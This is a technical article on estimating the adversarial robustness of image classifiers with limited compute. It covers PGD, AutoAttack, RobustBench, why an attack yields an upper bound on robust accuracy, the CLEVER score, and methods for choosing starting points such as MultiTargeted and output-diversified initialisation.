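# Adaptive Attacks for Estimating Adversarial Robustness with Limited Compute

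## Robust accuracy and the attacks that measure it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly. Nobody can try every possible change to a picture, so researchers estimate robustness by running an attack, which searches for a harmful change to each test image, and counting the images for which it finds none. A short search misses changes that a longer one would find, which makes the model look more robust than it is, but a thorough search over thousands of images takes a lot of computation. Much of the work on adversarial attacks aims to get a reliable count with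 less computation.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered in a way that makes a model misclassify it. The best-known illustration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, labelled the original "panda" and the altered version "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture.

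Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes each pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even when ε is small. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how fast the model's error rises as each pixel's value rises.

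A classifier f takes an image x and returns a score, called a logit, for each of C classes. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The true class is y, and the attacker's change to the image is δ.

The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Two less common choices are ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of values changed. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas an ℓ0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest size of δ allowed in a stated norm. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 (about 3% of the full range) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko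 and colleagues, 2020) took these values from earlier work, which chose them so that the true class of the picture should stay the same. It also assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients.

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

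The difficulty sits in the words "for every". Computing R exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so its value is usually unknown. What researchers report is an attack estimate, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is never below the true robust accuracy on the same images, because an attack can overlook an adversarial example but cannot invent one. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, is never above it.)

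Robust accuracy at a single radius is also only one point on the curve of accuracy against radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the curves of two models can cross, so the model that is more robust at one radius is less robust at another. When they moved the ℓ2 radius away from the usual value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

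### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow's attack makes one jump of size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues, who took many smaller steps and clipped the result to the allowed range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this kind of attack from random starting points under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), and it became the standard white-box attack. Despite the name, the attack climbs. It raises the model's loss L, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, by repeating the update

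$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set.

With a radius of 8, a pixel with value 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A random starting point might put it at 103. If the gradient is then positive three times in a row, steps of 2 move the pixel to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. The attack updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image this way at once, and the projection also keeps each value between 0 and 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer.

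The researcher has to choose the step size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a radius ε of 8/255, a step of ε/10, and 20 or 100 iterations, which are typical settings in current papers. Twenty steps of ε/10 add up to 2ε, just enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The search may never reach the far end if the step is much smaller, and it keeps overshooting if the step is much larger.

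A restart runs the attack again from a new starting point, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images. The loss leveled off after a few iterations, and the final values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much better solutions than PGD. But they used only cross-entropy loss, and the choice of loss turned out to matter a good deal.

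Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Writing z for the logits and p for the probabilities that the model derives from them, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

If the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient in the gradient is close to 0, and the computer may round the result to exactly 0. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. An attack that relies on those gradients fails and can greatly overestimate robust accuracy.

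Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the obstacle to an attack can be as superficial as the scale of the logits. They took a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD with cross-entropy ineffective. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, the same attack estimated robustness much more accurately. On the unmodified model, an attack with cross-entropy left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while a combination of stronger attacks left 40.22%.

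The margin loss avoids the worst of this. It is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score,

$$M = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

and it is positive when the attack has succeeded. Its gradient does not fade as the model grows more confident. It does depend on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could still mask gradients.

Each PGD iteration takes one forward pass, which computes the logits from the image, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) count iterations. Scionis and colleagues add up forward and backward passes, so 100 iterations of PGD count as 200. Their unit also covers attacks that use no backward passes. Running PGD for 100 iterations with five restarts on the 10,000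 test images of CIFAR-10 takes up to ten million passes.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had broken many published defences that had looked strong in their authors' own tests. Croce and Hein blamed badly tuned step sizes, the cross-entropy loss, and reliance on a single kind of attack, and they built AutoAttack to remove all three problems. AutoAttack is an attack ensemble, which means it uses several attacks on the same images and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Its settings stay the same for every model. It has been the reference procedure for image classifiers ever since.

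Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size and leaves the user to choose only the number of iterations. The first step is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 iterations, Auto-PGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step was not halved there. After a halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long first phase explores the allowed set, and the shorter later phases refine what it found. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

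The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to be immune to rescaling:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{M}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here M is the margin loss, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4, the margin loss is −3 and the DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the margin loss to −300 and makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, but the DLR stays at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time and works through the nine that score highest on the original image.

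On the 43 models Croce and Hein tested, changing the loss lowered estimated robust accuracy more than changing the step-size rule did. They compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Its average estimate was 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%.

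The third member, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, whereas PGD looks for any adversarial example within the radius ε. The size of the perturbation FAB finds approximates the minimal adversarial distance, and the image counts as broken if that size is at most ε. At each iteration, FAB treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It needs gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, and it often works on models where PGD fails.

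Square, the fourth attack in AutoAttack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not hinder it. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image, each of which takes one forward pass.

AutoAttack combines different attacks because each can fail badly alone. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy estimated robust accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced the estimate to zero. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, so the estimate stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.28%, while Square alone reduced it to 20.44%. Across 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

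The four attacks run in sequence, each only on unbroken inputs, the correctly classified images for which no earlier attack has found an adversarial example. One adversarial example is enough to count an image as broken, so attacking it again could not change the count. The software that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute for *RobustBench* includes a demonstration on 50 images, of which the model classifies 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of these. The DLR version then runs on the remaining 27 and breaks one more, leaving 26 of the 50 images unbroken, an estimated robust accuracy of 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same images gives an estimate of 58%.

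On models that do not mask gradients, AutoAttack's extra attacks add little to PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 63.9% under 100-step PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack for a robust ImageNet model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square found no adversarial examples that Auto-PGD had missed, and describes this as consistent with the absence of masking. But if Square lowers the estimate by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, AutoAttack prints a warning that the result may be unreliable.

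### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy, as estimated by attacks at a fixed norm and radius. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model, and if another attack has produced a lower figure, they list that as the "best known" robust accuracy. They accept only models that have generally non-zero gradients and no randomness or optimisation loop in the forward pass. They argue that defences outside these limits often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

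The RobustBench ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 lists 98 defended models, none newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the same count, along with 30 models for ImageNet. The lack of newer entries may reflect how the list is maintained as much as the pace of research. The top model is a large network from 2024 made robust by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. It classifies 93.68% of test images correctly when they are clean and 73.71% under attack. The early model by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. An ordinary undefended network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack.

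The "best known" column exists for cases like MeanSparse, the second-place model. MeanSparse adds an operation to the first-place network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader. A further attack, which replaced that operation with a smooth approximation during the backward pass, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and names MeanSparse the most robust model, while the leaderboard sorts by the lower figure. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the top RobustBench entry reaches only 42.66%. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.69%, according to Bunzel, and an undefended ResNet-50 in the ImageNet table of *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) falls from 76.52% to zero.

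Estimates of this quality take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues call AutoAttack inefficient because of the number of iterations it needs, and Scionis and colleagues report that it uses up to 7,566 forward and backward passes in their ℓ2 comparison. Some researchers reduce the compute by running less of the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and attacks a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The best defences take the most compute to evaluate, because an image that never breaks goes through all four attacks in full. For the model in first place on CIFAR-10, about 7,400 of the 10,000 test images survive, and Square alone uses some 37 million forward passes on them.

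## Whether an attack gives an upper or a lower bound on robustness

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is at most that, and a better attack might lower the bound. Yet researchers often say that attacks look for a "lower bound", and they mean different things by the term.

### The inequality and its proof

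For a fixed model, test set, norm and perturbation radius,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack estimate}$$

To prove it, let K be the set of test images with a valid proof of robustness, T the set that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and S the set that it still classifies correctly after an attack. A valid proof guarantees that the model classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation, so K ⊆ T. An image in T has no adversarial example for the attack to find, so T ⊆ S. Hence |K| ≤ |T| ≤ |S|, and dividing by the number of test images gives the inequality.

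Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, obtained all three numbers for a small classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. Given enough time, their solver either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists, and at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 it did one or the other for every test image. The true robust accuracy was 95.62%. PGD gave an estimate of 95.89%, and the best earlier proofs covered 94.18% of the images.

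The upper bound holds only if the evaluator checks each success. The perturbation must lie within the radius, the pixel values must stay in range, and the model under test must misclassify the perturbed image. A bug that lets perturbations grow slightly too large can push the estimate below the true value. The bound also applies only to the images attacked. If an evaluator attacks 1,000 of 10,000 test images and the attack fails on half, the figure for the full set could differ by a point or two in either direction by chance.

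A matching statement holds for distances. Write d\*(x) for the minimal adversarial distance of an image, d_A(x) for the size of the perturbation that attack A found, and r(x) for a radius within which a proof rules out adversarial examples. Then

$$r(x) \;\le\; d^*(x) \;\le\; d_A(x)$$

The attack's distance is at least d\* because d\* is the minimum over all successful perturbations. Scionis and colleagues use attack distances in place of d\* to draw the curve of robust accuracy against radius, so their curve lies on or above the true one at every radius.

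The average size of the perturbations an attack finds is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true average minimal distance only if the attack succeeds on every image. Suppose two images have minimal distances of 1 and 5, and an attack finds a perturbation of size 1.2 for the first and none for the second. The average over its successes is 1.2, but the true average is 3.

### Adding attacks and iterations

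Let S_A be the set of images that attack A fails to break, and S_B the set that attack B fails to break. Running both attacks leaves only the images in S_A ∩ S_B unbroken. This set is no larger than either S_A or S_B, and it still contains every truly robust image. An extra attack can therefore lower the robustness estimate but cannot raise it. The same is true of extra restarts and iterations.

This holds only if the evaluator keeps earlier successes. PGD might reach a misclassified point at iteration 12 and return to a correctly classified one by iteration 20, and a program that checks only the final point would miss the success. A longer run can also miss an image that a shorter run broke. Auto-PGD, for example, scales its checkpoints to the length of the run, so a run of 200 iterations can follow a different path from a run of 100.

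One attack can use more compute than another and still give a higher estimate of robustness. Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack left 59.53% of images correctly classified by RST, a CIFAR-10 model. ODI, a version of PGD that picks its starting points by pushing the logits in a random direction, left 59.44% with a small fraction of the compute. Both figures are upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better bound.

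Suppose a model classifies nine of ten inputs correctly, and four of those nine are truly robust. Attack A leaves six inputs correctly classified, attack B leaves five, and a certificate proves two robust.

| Input | Correct when clean | Truly robust | Left by A | Left by B | Left by A and B together | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
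| 5, 6 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 8, 9 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Total** | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

B is the stronger attack overall, but A breaks input 7, which B misses. Together they lower the estimate to 40%, which is the true robust accuracy. The evaluator can't know this, because the "truly robust" column isn't available in practice. The evaluator can conclude only that the true value lies between 20% and 40%, and that inputs 3 and 4 are undecided. A hundred more attacks would also fail on those two inputs, but the failures wouldn't prove that the inputs are robust.

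### Three meanings of "lower bound"

Liu and colleagues define evaluation as the search for a model's "lower bound of robustness", given a number of iterations and a test set. They mean the value that estimates of robust accuracy fall towards as attacks improve, which is 40% in the example where the estimates go from 60% to 50% to 40%. This value is the true robust accuracy if compute is unlimited, but it may be higher with a fixed compute budget, since some adversarial examples may be too hard to find in the iterations allowed.

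Research on verification, which tries to prove properties of networks, often uses the phrase to refer to errors. Tjeng and colleagues define adversarial error as the share of test images that are not robust, which is one minus the true robust accuracy. Each adversarial example proves that one image is not robust, so an attack gives a lower bound on adversarial error. In the example, A proves an error of at least 40%, and A and B together prove at least 60%. The certificate proves that the error is at most 80%.

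A third usage appears in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes certificates as giving a lower bound on "worst-case robust accuracy". A certificate proves that accuracy under attack cannot fall below a certain value, which is 20% in the example.

An attack proves a lower bound on adversarial error or, equivalently, an upper bound on robust accuracy. This upper bound can be close to the true robust accuracy, but the attack's results don't show how close. An attack can't prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, because failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

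### A defence that fell from 77.68% to 0.89%

One of the CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues attacked shows how loose an upper bound can be. The model, which they call "Regularization", comes from an early version of Jin and Rinard's *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Jin and Rinard add a penalty to the training loss instead of training on adversarial examples. For each training image, they take two random points on opposite sides of it, at the edge of the allowed set, and penalise the network for treating them differently.

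The model classifies 90.84% of clean test images correctly. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers reported a robust accuracy of 77.68% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Accuracy was 52.77% under PGD with 100 iterations per image, 19.73% under ODI with about the same number of iterations, 1.35% under AutoAttack, and 0.89% under Liu and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Auto Attack (A3). They attribute the model's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

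All five figures are valid upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy. As an estimate, however, 77.68% was at least 76.79 points too high. PGD's 52.77% was also much too high, but no one could have known that from the figure alone. Only the last result, 0.89%, is certain to be close to the true value, because robust accuracy cannot be negative and the bound is therefore at most 0.89 points too high. An attack that fails on 60% of the images shows only that robust accuracy is somewhere between 0% and 60%.

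The inequality also helps to catch mismatched numbers. The current version of Jin and Rinard's paper reports 40% accuracy against a PGD attack adapted to the defence, and 21% certified accuracy at the same radius. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack on the same network and test images, so if the certificates are valid, the 21% must belong to a different network from the one whose accuracy A3 reduced to 0.89%.

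### Ranking models by their upper bounds

If model P's robust accuracy is at most 67% and model Q's is at most 66%, we still don't know which is more robust, because P's bound may be loose and Q's tight. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PGD left 66.72% of the images correctly classified by a model called Interpolation and 66.75% by a large adversarially trained network called ULAT. A3 left 36.21% for Interpolation and 65.78% for ULAT.

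Ranking models by an upper bound also tends to put those with the loosest bounds at the top. The three highest reported robust accuracies for the CIFAR-10 models in the same comparison were 79.67%, 77.68% and 68.70%. A3 reduced them to 39.83%, 0.89% and 36.21%. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that an attack is a substitute for the true worst case, and a model can do well against the substitute without becoming more robust. They call such a model "obscured" to the attack. Using gradient-free attacks, they reduced the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

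Rankings by attack estimates can still be informative. For the five models with the lowest errors under A3, the PGD estimate was between 0.9 and 1.0 points above the A3 estimate, so both attacks put them in the same order. But this nearly constant gap was observed in experiments on those models, and a new defence may not show it. Proving that P is more robust than Q requires P's certified accuracy to be higher than Q's attack estimate.

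### Classifiers that answer at random

The proof assumed that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, which isn't true of some defences. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) examines models that apply transformations randomly chosen from a pool of 33 to each image before classifying it. Such a model can classify the same perturbed image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

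Suppose such a model answers correctly with probability 95% at every point in the allowed set, so its true accuracy under attack is 95%. If an attack queries the model 100 times per image and counts the image as broken at the first mistake, an image survives with probability 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The estimated accuracy would therefore be about 0.6%, far below the true value, because the usual rule of keeping every success also counts the model's random mistakes as successful attacks.

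Redefining robust accuracy as the average probability of a correct answer under the worst allowed perturbation of each image restores the inequality. The attacker must choose one perturbation per image, and the evaluator must then test it with fresh random draws. Accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on average, although any single measurement can fall below the true value by chance. When comparing several attacks, the evaluator should choose the best perturbation first and then test it with new draws. Otherwise the choice favours perturbations that succeeded only by chance.

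### The CLEVER score

CLEVER is an attempt to estimate robustness from below without running an attack or proving anything. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a genuine lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. For a correctly classified image x with true class y,

$$d^*(x) \;\ge\; \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{L_j}$$

The numerator is the true class's lead over class j. L_j is a local Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which that lead can change within a ball around x. If the lead is 6 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least 3 units. The bound holds only up to the radius of the ball.

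Computing L_j exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They sample 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the gradient of the lead at each, and keep the largest gradient norm. They repeat this 500 times, fit a reverse Weibull distribution (a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit) to the 500 values, and use its upper end as the estimate of L_j. This takes 512,000 gradients for each image and wrong class, far more than a typical PGD run.

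If the estimated L_j is too low, the score is too high and may exceed the minimal adversarial distance, whereas if the estimated L_j is too high, the score is a valid but looser lower bound. The user doesn't know which has happened, so they can't treat the score as a bound in either direction.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) compared CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant with exact values on networks small enough to solve exactly. The estimates were on average 37% too low on networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data. An estimate 37% too low makes the resulting score about 59% higher than the proved bound. On the digits, CLEVER's statistical fit was only slightly more accurate than taking the largest gradient from a random sample, which gave an estimate 42% too low.

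Errors can also be rare and large. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that CLEVER's estimates of the constant were usually about 1% lower than those from a method that gives guaranteed bounds. But at one point in the training of one network, CLEVER's estimate was about 127, while its estimates at every other point were below 4. Only the guaranteed method could show that this outlier was a mistake.

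Some scores in Weng and colleagues' own experiments cannot be lower bounds. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, had an ℓ2 score higher than the size of an adversarial perturbation already found for that image. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. These percentages include only the errors that an attack exposed, and a stronger attack might expose more.

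Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which an undefended network's input is rounded to 255 levels per unit before classification. The rounding barely changes the model's behavior, since ordinary images already have that precision. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then scores the network as if it were constant, and therefore highly robust, although it is as easy to fool as before.

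CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The theory covers the new function, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a point on any of them arbitrarily small. Goodfellow added that rounding errors in a computer can have a similar effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their own network works. A designer who knows about a rounding step can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the step in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients, JPEG compression and reducing each colour channel to 3 bits. With BPDA,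 masking no longer inflated the score. When the target was the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.115 with JPEG and 0.102 with the reduced colours.

This answers the staircase example when the designer knows about the staircase. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knew the cause could remove it, and was more worried about users who didn't. BPDA also measures the slope of the smooth substitute, not the real model's. With 3-bit colour, the rounding thresholds are 32 brightness levels apart, so raising a pixel by one level can change the network's input by 32. A bound on the substitute's slope does not account for that jump.

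Weng and colleagues also proposed checking attacks against the CLEVER score. If the smallest perturbation an attack finds is much larger than the score, a stronger attack may exist, so it is reasonable to keep looking. A small gap between the two is only weak evidence that no stronger attack exists, because gradient masking can make both the attack's distance and the score too high.

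## Choosing where the attack starts

Changing an attack's starting point is sometimes enough to break an image that earlier runs missed, which tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy. Projected gradient descent increases the loss step by step, and it can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point. The model may still classify the image correctly there, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the allowed set. The tightly clustered losses in Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment suggested that the starting point hardly matters, but later experiments found this to be true for some models and badly wrong for others.

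Even a linear classifier can trap the attack. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a single input value and three classes. To put numbers on their example, suppose that the true class is 0, that the attacker may shift the input by any δ from −1 to 1, and that

$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

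The margin loss is the larger of these two differences. Plotted against δ, it forms a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. It rises to −0.2 at δ = 1, where the model is still correct, and to 0.5 at δ = −1, where the model predicts class 2. An attack that starts at δ = 0.1 and takes small steps moves toward δ = 1 and fails, however many iterations it runs.

### How many restarts are enough

A random start in this example lands on the left arm half the time, so one run succeeds with probability 0.5. In general, if one run succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of R independent runs succeeds is

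$$1-(1-p)^R$$

Two runs therefore succeed 75% of the time in the example. Harder images have a smaller p. With p = 0.05, a 95% chance of success takes 59 runs, or 5,900 iterations per image at 100 iterations per run. With p = 0.01, it takes 299 runs. When p is small, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p, so choosing starting points that double p roughly halves the compute.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same for each. Both assumptions hold when the evaluator attacks one image on one fixed model and draws every start independently from the same distribution. They fail if the runs share a random seed, because the runs are then copies of each other. They also fail for adaptive methods, which use the results of earlier runs to choose new starts.

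Applying the formula to a whole test set using the average p is also a mistake, because the average overstates what restarts will achieve unless all images have the same p. Suppose one run breaks 5 of 100 images. If every image has p = 0.05, 59 runs will break about 95 of them. But if five images have p = 1 and the others have p = 0, 59 runs will break only those five.

### Uniform random starts

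PGD usually draws the starting change to each pixel uniformly between −ε and ε. Two such starts are far apart in pixel space, but they produce nearly the same output. In Goodfellow's linear model, an attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the output by 3,072εm, where m is the size of each weight. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the shift they produce has a standard deviation of only εm√(3,072/3), or 32εm, which is 96 times smaller. Different runs therefore start with almost the same class scores as each other and tend to climb towards the same wrong class.

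On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues found that PGD stagnated and that adding restarts did not help. They took this as a sign that, for some test images, a random start is unlikely to lead to an adversarial example.

### A different target class at each restart

Their remedy, MultiTargeted, maximises z_t − z_y instead of the margin loss. Here y is the true class and t is a wrong class that changes at each restart. In the three-class example, the run aimed at class 1 ends at δ = 1 and fails. The run aimed at class 2 reaches δ = −1 from any starting point, because its loss is linear in δ rather than V-shaped. Together the two runs always succeed, compared with 75% of the time for two runs of ordinary PGD.

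Gowal and colleagues prove that this always finds the worst perturbation in C − 1 restarts if the model has C classes and is linear throughout a convex allowed set. A linear function on a convex set has no local maximum lower than its global maximum, so the starting point makes no difference. The highest value of the margin loss is the highest of the C − 1 maxima.

They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts broke 96.16% of the inputs that could be broken, but only 92.39% of those with only one wrong class within reach. Better-defended classifiers have fewer wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD does worst on the classifiers whose robustness is hardest to estimate tightly.

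The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, because they are not linear. But adversarially trained networks tend to behave almost linearly near their training images, and MultiTargeted worked well on them. With 180,000 iterations per image for each method, it lowered the estimate for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 44.51% to 44.05%, and for another robust network from 53.70% to 53.07%. On ImageNet, a network with denoising layers had looked more robust than a standard one under PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

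MNIST was the exception. With 1.8 million iterations per image, PGD left 88.21% of the images correctly classified, slightly fewer than the 88.43% left by MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues explain that this network is far from linear around its inputs, so even the loss for a single target class has local maxima, and using many restarts matters more than the choice of target.

Targeting every wrong class would take 999 runs per image on ImageNet, so an evaluator can target only the highest-scoring ones. Two target classes were enough to clearly beat PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks at equal compute. AutoAttack's targeted attacks use the same idea.

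### Output-diversified initialisation

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, keep the usual loss and spend the first few iterations of each run on moving the model's output in a random direction. This is the ODI method that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline. For each restart it draws a vector w with one component per class, each uniform between −1 and 1. Beginning from a uniform random point, it then repeats

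$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x^{k})}{\lVert \nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x^{k})\rVert_2}\right)\right)$$

where η is the step size. Positive components of w push the scores of their classes up, and negative ones push them down. Dividing by the gradient's length has no effect on its signs and matters only for ℓ2 attacks, which leave out the sign function. After two steps of size ε, the ordinary attack takes over. The direction takes no account of the true class, so a run may well begin by making the correct answer more secure.

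Tashiro and colleagues generated ten starts for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and measured diversity as the average distance between the starts' logits. The average distance was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for ODI. Two steps of PGD gave only 0.43, so ODI's diversity comes from its random directions and not from gradient steps alone.

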